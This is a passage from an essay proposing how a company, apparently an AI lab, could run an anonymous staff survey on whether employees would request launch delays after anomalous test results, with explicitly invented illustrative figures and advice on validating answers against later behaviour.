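### A survey that a lab could run

A company could do better than any of these surveys because it can invite all its staff and show that the respondents are real employees. It should hire an outside organisation to hold the answers. To stop people from replying twice, it could put one-time codes in identical envelopes and let each employee take one from a box, so that nobody would know which code belonged to whom.

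The questions should describe a concrete conflict, since almost everyone will agree that safety is important. For example: "Two days before a launch, a test gives an odd result. Finding out why would take two weeks and cost everyone on your team a tenth of this year's bonus. Would you ask for the delay?" The survey would then ask what share of her colleagues would do so, and whether her manager would agree. Different employees, chosen at random, could see different delays. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

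| Delay needed | Would ask for it | Average prediction for colleagues | Expect their manager to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days | 85% | 70% | 75% |
| Two weeks | 60% | 30% | 25% |
| Two months | 25% | 10% | 5% |

When a launch needs a two-week delay, staff greatly underestimate their colleagues' willingness to ask for it and expect their managers to refuse, so leaders could help by publishing the result and telling managers to agree. Most people wouldn't ask for a two-month delay even if they felt perfectly safe. Encouraging them to speak up would change little, and the company would have to rely on rules or outside testers to stop the launch.

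The company could use the crosswise model for the one or two questions that staff would find most dangerous, such as whether they have hidden a failed test. Using it for every question would make the results needlessly imprecise and tire people out.

The company should not let the results affect anyone's pay or promotion. If a manager's bonus depended on how many of his staff said they could ask for a delay, he would have a reason to tell them what to answer, and even an anonymous employee might comply to protect her team. A poor result should instead lead the company to review that department's past launches. Staff who want a slowdown may still exaggerate to influence the leaders, because anonymity also protects people who answer dishonestly.

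The outside organisation should release only totals for large groups, the exact questions and the response rate. The company should set the publication date before it sees the results, so that it can't quietly drop an embarrassing survey.

The last step is to compare the answers with what people later do. Suppose 60% of staff say they would ask for a two-week delay, and over the next year the company logs 40 unusual test results that each needed about two weeks to investigate. If engineers asked for a delay in only eight of those cases, they either overstated their readiness to ask or became afraid to. If managers agreed to seven of the eight requests, staff may have been wrong to expect refusal, though engineers may also have asked only when their case was very strong. The company should make this comparison by department, because doing it for individuals would require identifying who gave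 each answer.

For the same reason, the survey can't show that any particular person is sincere. A manager choosing someone to run the release review could use the 60% as his starting estimate for an engineer, but that estimate would be the same for everyone in her department. To distinguish her from a colleague, he would need to know something she had done that the colleague had not.
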